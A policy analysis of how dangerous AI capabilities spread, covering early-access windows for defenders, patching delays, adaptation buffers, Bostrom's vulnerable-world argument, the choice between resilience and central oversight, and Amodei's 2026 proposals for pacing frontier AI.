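Early access, as in Project Glasswing, helps only if the chosen defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let defenders finish at a rate of m per year and let the window last w years. The chance that a defender finishes in a short interval dt around time t is m e^(−mt) dt, and the chance that an adversary is still waiting then is e^(−st). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives:

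P = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w))

The first factor is the chance that the defender would beat the adversary if there were no deadline, and the second allows for the public release. With m = 4 (an average of three months to deploy protection) and a half-year window, P is about 74 per cent. Commey's baseline has a slower rate of 2.5, which gives 60 per cent.

| Average time to deploy protection | Three-month window | Six-month window | One-year window | No public release |
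|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (m = 4) | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 4.8 months (m = 2.5) | 42% | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| 12 months (m = 1) | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |

Extending the window from six months to a year adds only six percentage points to the fastest defenders' chance of finishing in time. Cutting a defender's time from a year to three months would add far more. Even a 74 per cent chance leaves about a quarter of defenders exposed, and an attacker can look for them.

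Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, explain why defenders need a head start at all. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a working exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Landolt and colleagues had a panel of AI models, playing security experts, estimate how likely each step is to succeed in a week with help from a given model. Adding up the average time for each step gives these totals for a single flaw:

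| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch ships |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better AI model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. When only the defender gets it, the patch ships first. In the full model, which also covers patch installation and attackers who learn about a flaw by studying its patch, the best window before public release is 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release.

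Landolt and colleagues describe the 24-week length of the head start as approximate, since it depends on an assumed cost of delay and on AI models' estimates rather than measurements. They also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the public release. At Commey's baseline rate, about 35 per cent of sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute within those 24 weeks, so the benefit is probably smaller than Landolt and colleagues estimate. Their finding that some head start is better than none is more robust, as it held in at least 80 per cent of simulations for each of four successive model releases.

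### How far to trust the numbers

Commey's parameters are illustrative, and the paper lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The measured lags between hosted and open-weight models do not provide these figures, because a group may be unable to use a model it can download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which is within a state agency's budget but not a small hospital's. When Commey adds a delay between release and use to the baseline, immediate release with safeguards beats early access for defenders only if defenders can use the model sooner than adversaries.

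The model also treats the two groups' waits as independent, although one open release can end both on the same day. Suppose open releases arrive at a rate of 0.70 a year and are the defenders' only route to a substitute, while adversaries also have private routes, such as theft and resale, with a combined rate of 0.25 a year. The average waits are the same as in the baseline, but adversaries now get a substitute first only 26 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent when the waits are independent. The rest of the time, both groups get one together. A company that closed the private routes would remove the adversaries' entire advantage without releasing anything.

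Constant rates are also unrealistic, because matching a given capability gets cheaper over time. If the rate at which adversaries find substitutes started at zero and rose steadily, with the same average wait of 1.05 years, 16 per cent would have a substitute after six months, compared with 38 per cent at a constant rate. After two years, 94 per cent would have one, compared with 85 per cent at a constant rate. A short restriction would therefore work better than the model implies, and a long one would work less well.

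Irreversible harm is the hardest part to quantify. Commey represents it as a one-time penalty of 0.38 units for release with safeguards. Nearly doubling that penalty would make immediate release rank below controlled access at the baseline, even with waiting times unchanged. If the danger is a pandemic, the right figure could be many times higher. The baseline assigns no such penalty to controlled access, although thieves could steal a hosted model or its provider could suddenly cut off people who rely on it.

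Commey also assumes that the laboratory fixes the length of the window in advance. A real provider can check whether defenders are finishing their work and extend the window if they are not, so starting with a restriction is more attractive than it is in the model.

### Adaptation buffers

If a restriction can only delay the spread of a capability, the value of the restriction depends on what people do with the time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when frontier models make a danger clear until attackers can easily get the same capability. She wants governments to use the buffer to build defences, because she thinks that trying to stop the spread indefinitely would be ineffective and oppressive.

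Toner's argument depends on what a policy is meant to control. A government that wants to limit who can build the most advanced AI can concentrate on the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. A government that wants to keep everyone from gaining one fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has a harder task each year because the ability needs less hardware. She compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually the authorities would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

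Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the open release of a dangerous capability, or researchers can recognise the danger earlier, for example by testing how much current models help novices. Earlier warning has the advantage of not keeping a useful model from anyone. A buffer may still be too short, and a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. Toner does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience of adapting to that.

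In Commey's model, the buffer ends at a different time for each kind of attacker, so defenders may need protection against a foreign intelligence agency a year or more before they need it against lone criminals.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a way to decide what to do with the time. They describe a chain of events in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows and the harm leads to wider damage. Supply-side controls mostly act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, as in these examples for a cyberattack on an electricity grid:

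- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt. Governments can agree to prosecute attackers across borders and get better at detecting intruders.
- **Defence** keeps an attempted attack from succeeding. Grid operators can patch flaws and share warnings.
- **Remedy** limits the damage from a successful attack. Hospitals can keep backup power, and engineers can practise restarting the grid.

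Remedies such as backup power are especially useful when nobody knows which attacker will get a capability first, because they work whichever model the attacker used.

Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure the results. They define resilience as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle, and they recommend that companies release models in stages to allow time for it. But knowing what to do is often not enough. They point out that governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

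In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) likewise worry that early access to models alone would mainly protect the organisations that are already best defended. Glasswing's launch partners include some of the world's most capable software companies, while many hospitals, ports and water utilities run old systems with few security staff. These organisations need someone to turn a model into a tool that fits their work, and engineers to install it without interrupting services. Security companies have little incentive to serve such small and varied customers, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for the work and decide who gets help first. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching tools for hospitals.

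### How long defences take

In cybersecurity, AI has made flaws much easier to find, but people still have to check and fix them. In May 2026 Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average probably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched. By then, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

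Anthropic (2026) says that by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws of all kinds to 680 open-source projects, and that maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. The share should rise, because some reports were recent and others may have been false alarms. But Anthropic's models had found about 38,000 possible flaws in total, most of which no outside expert had reviewed. Installing patches adds to the delay. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to fix a known flaw in their systems.

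Companies that repair their own code can be much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In Commey's terms, m is high for a company with paid engineers and low for a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings, so one window cannot suit both.

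The biological example is the update to DNA-screening software that followed Microsoft's discovery of a weakness. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the work began with a concern Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, had in autumn 2023. The group that prepared the update in confidence brought in people who could have reproduced the finding within hours, since keeping it from them would have achieved little. Developing and distributing a fix took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The group published its results in October 2025, about two years after Horvitz raised the concern.

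Ten months is long by the standards of Commey's model. If that were the average, a six-month window would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time against adversaries with the baseline rate. The group succeeded partly because it controlled when it published and only a limited number of companies needed the fix.

The group was also repairing an existing defence, which is much quicker than creating one. According to *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting biological threats that involve AI, the industry has updated its voluntary screening standards twice since 2009. Sixteen years after those standards appeared, the European Union still had only a proposal for binding rules.

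## Does the spread of knowledge strengthen or weaken the case for central oversight?

Once millions of people hold a dangerous capability, either some authority has to oversee them all or society has to withstand the harm a few of them cause. Supporters of central oversight argue that the spread of knowledge makes oversight more urgent, while opponents argue that it makes oversight unworkable.

### The argument for overseeing every holder

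In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation, Bostrom means harm at least as bad as 15 per cent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

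In his main example, he imagines that Leo Szilard had found a way in 1933 to cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. To persuade other physicists to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the excluded physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. Confiscating all glass would have been no easier than keeping the secret.

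Applied to AI, the argument has five steps:

1. Some capability will let a small group cause a catastrophe.
2. That capability will spread to many people.
3. At least one of them will use it.
4. Defences will not prevent or contain the harm.
5. Only an authority that oversees every holder can stop it.

Bostrom argues that such oversight would require extremely effective policing within each state. It would also require global governance strong enough to make every state take part, since a pandemic could start in the one country that refused.

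Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear similar attacks but propose less central oversight. They want governments to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small hostile states, by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights and making AI companies guard against misuse. The superpowers would restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that sought dominance. They reject a single national project to monopolise advanced AI because they expect rivals to attack it. Each superpower would therefore oversee its own companies, with no world authority above the superpowers.

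### How well the premises hold

The claim that a small group could cause a catastrophe is easiest to defend in biology, because a virus multiplies after its release. Bostrom asks what would happen if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive that, but civilisation probably would not survive if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions. Nobody has shown that present AI models make this possible. Aum Shinrikyo, Hendrycks and colleagues' example of such a group, killed 13 people with a chemical weapon in 1995, and few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed even harmless laboratory tasks. For cyberattacks, Hendrycks and colleagues describe hackers using thermostats to cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. That would be a disaster, but probably well short of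 Bostrom's threshold.

The evidence that capabilities will spread is stronger, at least for software. Open-weight models have recently matched hosted ones within months. A capability that also requires a laboratory and hands-on skill will reach fewer people.

Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people. The figure is a guess, and such people may also be worse than average at finishing a long project, although this matters less as AI models do more of the work.

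Bostrom thinks that halving the number of attackers might cut the risk of devastation by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be. One that lets a single person kill a million people may be about as likely as one that lets a person kill ten million, or a hundred million. Halving the number of attackers changes the outcome only if the technology's power is within a factor of two of the level needed for devastation. A factor of two is 0.30 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 2 = 0.30), which is 10 per cent of a range of three such steps and 5 per cent of a range of six. A control that halved the number of people with access would reduce the chance of devastation by the same small amount, although it would still halve the expected number of attacks.

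Whether defences will be enough depends on the target. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They consider other cases debatable. They would therefore restrict AI that can engineer biological weapons or attack power and water systems, whose operators may leave flaws unpatched for years. They accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. But the same open-weight model may help people attack both a browser and a water plant, and its developer cannot release it for use on one but not the other.

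The weakest claim is that only a universal authority can prevent catastrophe. Bostrom reaches it by ruling out the alternatives: others can rediscover secret information, the necessary materials may be everywhere, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. This argument works for his hypothetical bomb made of glass and batteries, but in biology a limited authority can still act at some points. Bostrom suggests background checks for some laboratory staff and DNA synthesis by a small number of closely monitored providers. Ruling out the alternatives also does not show that central oversight would work, and Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build the surveillance and global governance he describes.

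### The case for resilience

The opposing argument starts from the difficulty of enforcement. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make it in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that an intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

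Nuclear controls were costly but partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, and expect governments that try to keep a capability scarce to take ever stronger measures. Chip controls cannot remove a capability that open-weight models already have, so officials would next restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. One cheaper training method could make all these restrictions ineffective. New dual-use technologies would raise the same problem, so governments would probably keep these powers permanently.

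Kapoor and Narayanan point out that governments have overreached before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge a case that favours stronger powers, in which American society accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

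Those who argue for resilience draw their main evidence from computer security. Fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, have for years worked on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders had better access to their own systems and got more use out of the tools. The early internet is a less reassuring example, because for a time 15-year-olds could take major websites offline. The comparison with fuzzers is also imperfect, because an AI model can write the attack as well as find the flaw.

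Kapoor and Narayanan accept some controls. They consider chip export controls a modest measure and think restricting the strongest models may help in the short run. If such restrictions gain only a few months, they want governments to put most of their effort into resilience, through bug bounties, help for hospitals and schools, and checks on orders for dangerous biological materials. Kemp similarly concluded that denying centrifuges to states has limits, but focused on states' motives rather than resilience.

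### Foreign answers to the June order

The American order of 12 June 2026 against two Anthropic models was a small test of central control by one country. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could run it on its own computers. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

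Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to American policy. The order probably influenced the marketing and perhaps the timing, but not the decision to build. The order still gave foreign customers a reason to consider substitutes, which developers had ready.

Many customers had already switched to Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models, these models' share of traffic rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* adds that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads on Hugging Face, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models from Qwen. An American authority acting alone would have no direct power over the developers of many of the models people use.

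Graylin and Rosenwasser nevertheless support domestic regulation. They point out that China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, and that more than 700 models had been through the process by the end of 2025. Registration on this scale is practical when companies need permission to reach customers, but it doesn't help the authorities find someone who downloads a model and runs it privately.

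### Where resilience may fail

Biological defences take much longer to prepare than software patches. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) argue in *The Next Mythos Moments* that Anthropic's Mythos was a fairly easy case because companies such as Mozilla could use it privately to fix their own code. If a model made biological weapons much easier to develop, governments that waited until its release to start preparing vaccines and stockpiles could not expect to finish in time.

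Some attacks may have no adequate defence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative. The United States spent heavily on it in the hope of making nuclear missiles obsolete, but it never produced a reliable shield. A society that relied only on resilience against such a weapon would be safe only if nobody used it.

The two sides agree on much of what to do now. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want DNA screening, monitoring for new pathogens and stocks of protective equipment, and Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend screening. They differ on what to do if these defences are not ready. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. It is hard to build because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many organisations, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order.

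### Greater need and weaker control

Whether the world needs oversight and whether oversight would work are separate questions, and diffusion pushes the answers in opposite directions. Suppose that N people hold a capability and each has a chance q of trying to cause a catastrophe with it. If overseers stop a share r of the attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is:

A = N × q × (1 − r)

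The table uses Bostrom's figure of one person in a million for q and shows how reliable the overseers must be to keep A at or below 0.1.

| Holders | Expected attackers | Share of attempts that overseers must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | None |
| 1 million | 1 | 90% |
| 100 million | 100 | 99.9% |

Oversight would be easiest when only 1,000 people have the knowledge, but it is hardly needed then. With 100 million holders, overseers would have to be almost perfect, and they would be looking for people who had so far only downloaded a file. If they wrongly suspected one holder in 1,000, they would have 100,000 innocent suspects, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter, but only after attacks had destroyed several major cities.

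Defences can reduce the number of successful attacks without defenders knowing who the holders are. If defences stop a share d of the attempts that get past the overseers, the expected number of successful attacks becomes N × q × (1 − r) × (1 − d). With 100 million holders, overseers who stopped 90 per cent of attempts and defences that stopped 99 per cent of the rest would together meet the same target. This optimistically assumes that attackers who evade the overseers are no better than the others at getting past defences. A 99 per cent success rate may also be unachievable in biology, where Leicht and Phillips-Robins call perfect resilience nearly impossible.

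### Overseeing what is still concentrated

An intermediate position is to oversee the few organisations that can create new capabilities, and to accept that older ones will spread. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that records the buyer, buyers would report every resale, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. Chips could also report their approximate location and stop working if someone smuggled them abroad. Governments could then see who was able to train a frontier model, and would not need to monitor everyone who runs an old one.

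Tracking chips becomes less effective over time. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that computing power and test performance are over 95 per cent correlated, but better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for any given ability. Tracking chips is therefore most useful for revealing the next frontier and gaining time to adapt, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. A treaty to restrict AI research could slow the decline in effectiveness, but governments would then have to monitor many more people.

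Protecting research secrets also has limits. Hendrycks and colleagues write that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would damage the companies. They therefore aim for security that could stop terrorists and rogue employees, and consider protection against a superpower implausible. That level of security is reasonable if China also keeps its most dangerous models private, but it offers little protection if a Chinese developer publishes one.

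One proposal is an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. This would require much less of governments than halting development. China and the United States could both keep building the models, and neither would gain if terrorists obtained one. Everyone would notice a violation, but by then the release could not be reversed.

Within each country, Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing because good safety practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. They would presume developers partly responsible when someone uses their models to cause great harm. That gives a rich company a strong incentive to be careful, but a small developer could never pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a foreign one might ignore the judgment. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control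 the Future* proposes focusing instead on the cloud services, identity checks and monitoring tools through which people use AI. Such measures would not affect people who run open-weight models themselves.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

The most detailed recent plan of this intermediate kind comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He turned this into principles for legislation in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

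- Companies would assess risks before they train a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or approved outsiders would test models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait.
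- Safety and security standards would rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities could stop a company that did not meet them.

Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. On its own initiative, Anthropic has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, and is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next generation.

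These rules would apply where knowledge is most concentrated, inside companies whose models help to build their successors. They would not make existing open-weight models less available. American companies also could not wait indefinitely. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese developers. If each 90-day wait set progress back by 90 days and China did not slow down, two to four waits would use up the lead. The actual delay would be shorter, because human researchers could continue to work with older models.

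Some critics consider Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei intends the principles as a minimum but still finds Anthropic's standards inadequate. Amodei had already argued that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to the Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China suspects that American calls to slow down are meant to stop it from catching up, which would make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

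### The charge of regulatory capture

In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. He raised the issue again after Amodei's September essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces a post in which he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could not afford the rules, and that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to Anthropic.

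Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that the company's leaders sincerely believe in the dangers they describe. But sincere people can still propose rules that protect their business, so it is more useful to ask whom each rule would burden. A compulsory wait would hurt the leading company most, since it has the strongest model to put to work. Testing and resident evaluators would burden a start-up more, because it would face all of these requirements just as it caught up with the leaders. A ban on open weights would help hosted providers most by removing their cheapest competition.

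Two of Sacks's complaints have looked weaker since November. He had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, but Amodei would keep liability. Anthropic has also slowed down without permission, as Sacks suggested, although one company's restraint does not slow its competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The concern about evaluators is harder to dismiss, but a government could address much of it by choosing and paying the evaluators itself.

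### Who controls the overseers

An authority strong enough to prevent catastrophe could also do great harm. Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that it could protect a despotic government from rebellion, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. Keeping the system switched off until an emergency would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever took power later could turn it on. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before it can operate.

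Control over a few companies is far less intrusive, but it still gives officials influence over what millions of people can ask and read. In Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), Sacks predicts that a federal AI department would refuse to approve models until developers suppressed views that officials disliked. He offers no evidence that anyone plans this, but officials who can block a product for one reason can threaten to block it for others. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly complains that Amodei's essay discusses at length how to make AI trustworthy but never how to make regulators trustworthy.

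The government can exercise arbitrary power over AI even without formal authority. Before the June order, the White House had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that officials had no specific legal power to block a model and no published threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if civilian agencies are not ready for the next crisis, intelligence and military agencies may take over and evaluate models in secret. A law with clear limits could therefore reduce the risk of abuse. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court.

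### A dangerous capability six months away

Suppose evaluators find a dangerous ability in a hosted model in December 2026 and expect open-weight models to match it by June 2027. The three positions lead to different plans.

| Position | Before June | After an open release | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversee every holder | Stop all capable developers from publishing | Find and monitor the people who have the weights | One developer or country that refuses |
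| Build resilience | Pay for patches, screening and emergency supplies | Keep improving them | Defences that take more than six months |
| Oversee concentrated holders | Test models, protect weights and seek a delay from the leading open-weight developers | Rely on the defences built in the meantime | Defenders who do not use the extra time |

When a model can find software flaws, most of the effort should go to resilience. Open-source maintainers already receive far more flaw reports than they can handle, so paying more people to check and fix code would help quickly. A lasting ban on these models would take a useful tool from maintainers while foreign developers kept improving their own models. A short delay in release would help if defenders could use the hosted model in the meantime.

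If the ability is redesigning dangerous proteins to evade DNA screening, the length of the delay matters more. The last comparable fix took ten months. If work on a new fix began at once and also took ten months, a three-month delay to the open release would end a month before the fix was ready, and a five-month delay would end a month after. Neither delay would help much if the defence took three years to build. In that case a permanent ban on publishing the weights would be more valuable than a delay, even though someone might break it.

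The American government could not secure either on its own, because Chinese companies develop most of the leading open-weight models. Under China's draft export rules, the Chinese government would learn of a release in advance and could object. American officials would have to persuade that government or the developers. New American legislation would probably come too late for this case. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, while overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes. Negotiators might still get a few months from the Chinese government, but officials could not count on that in December and would have to start the slowest defences immediately.
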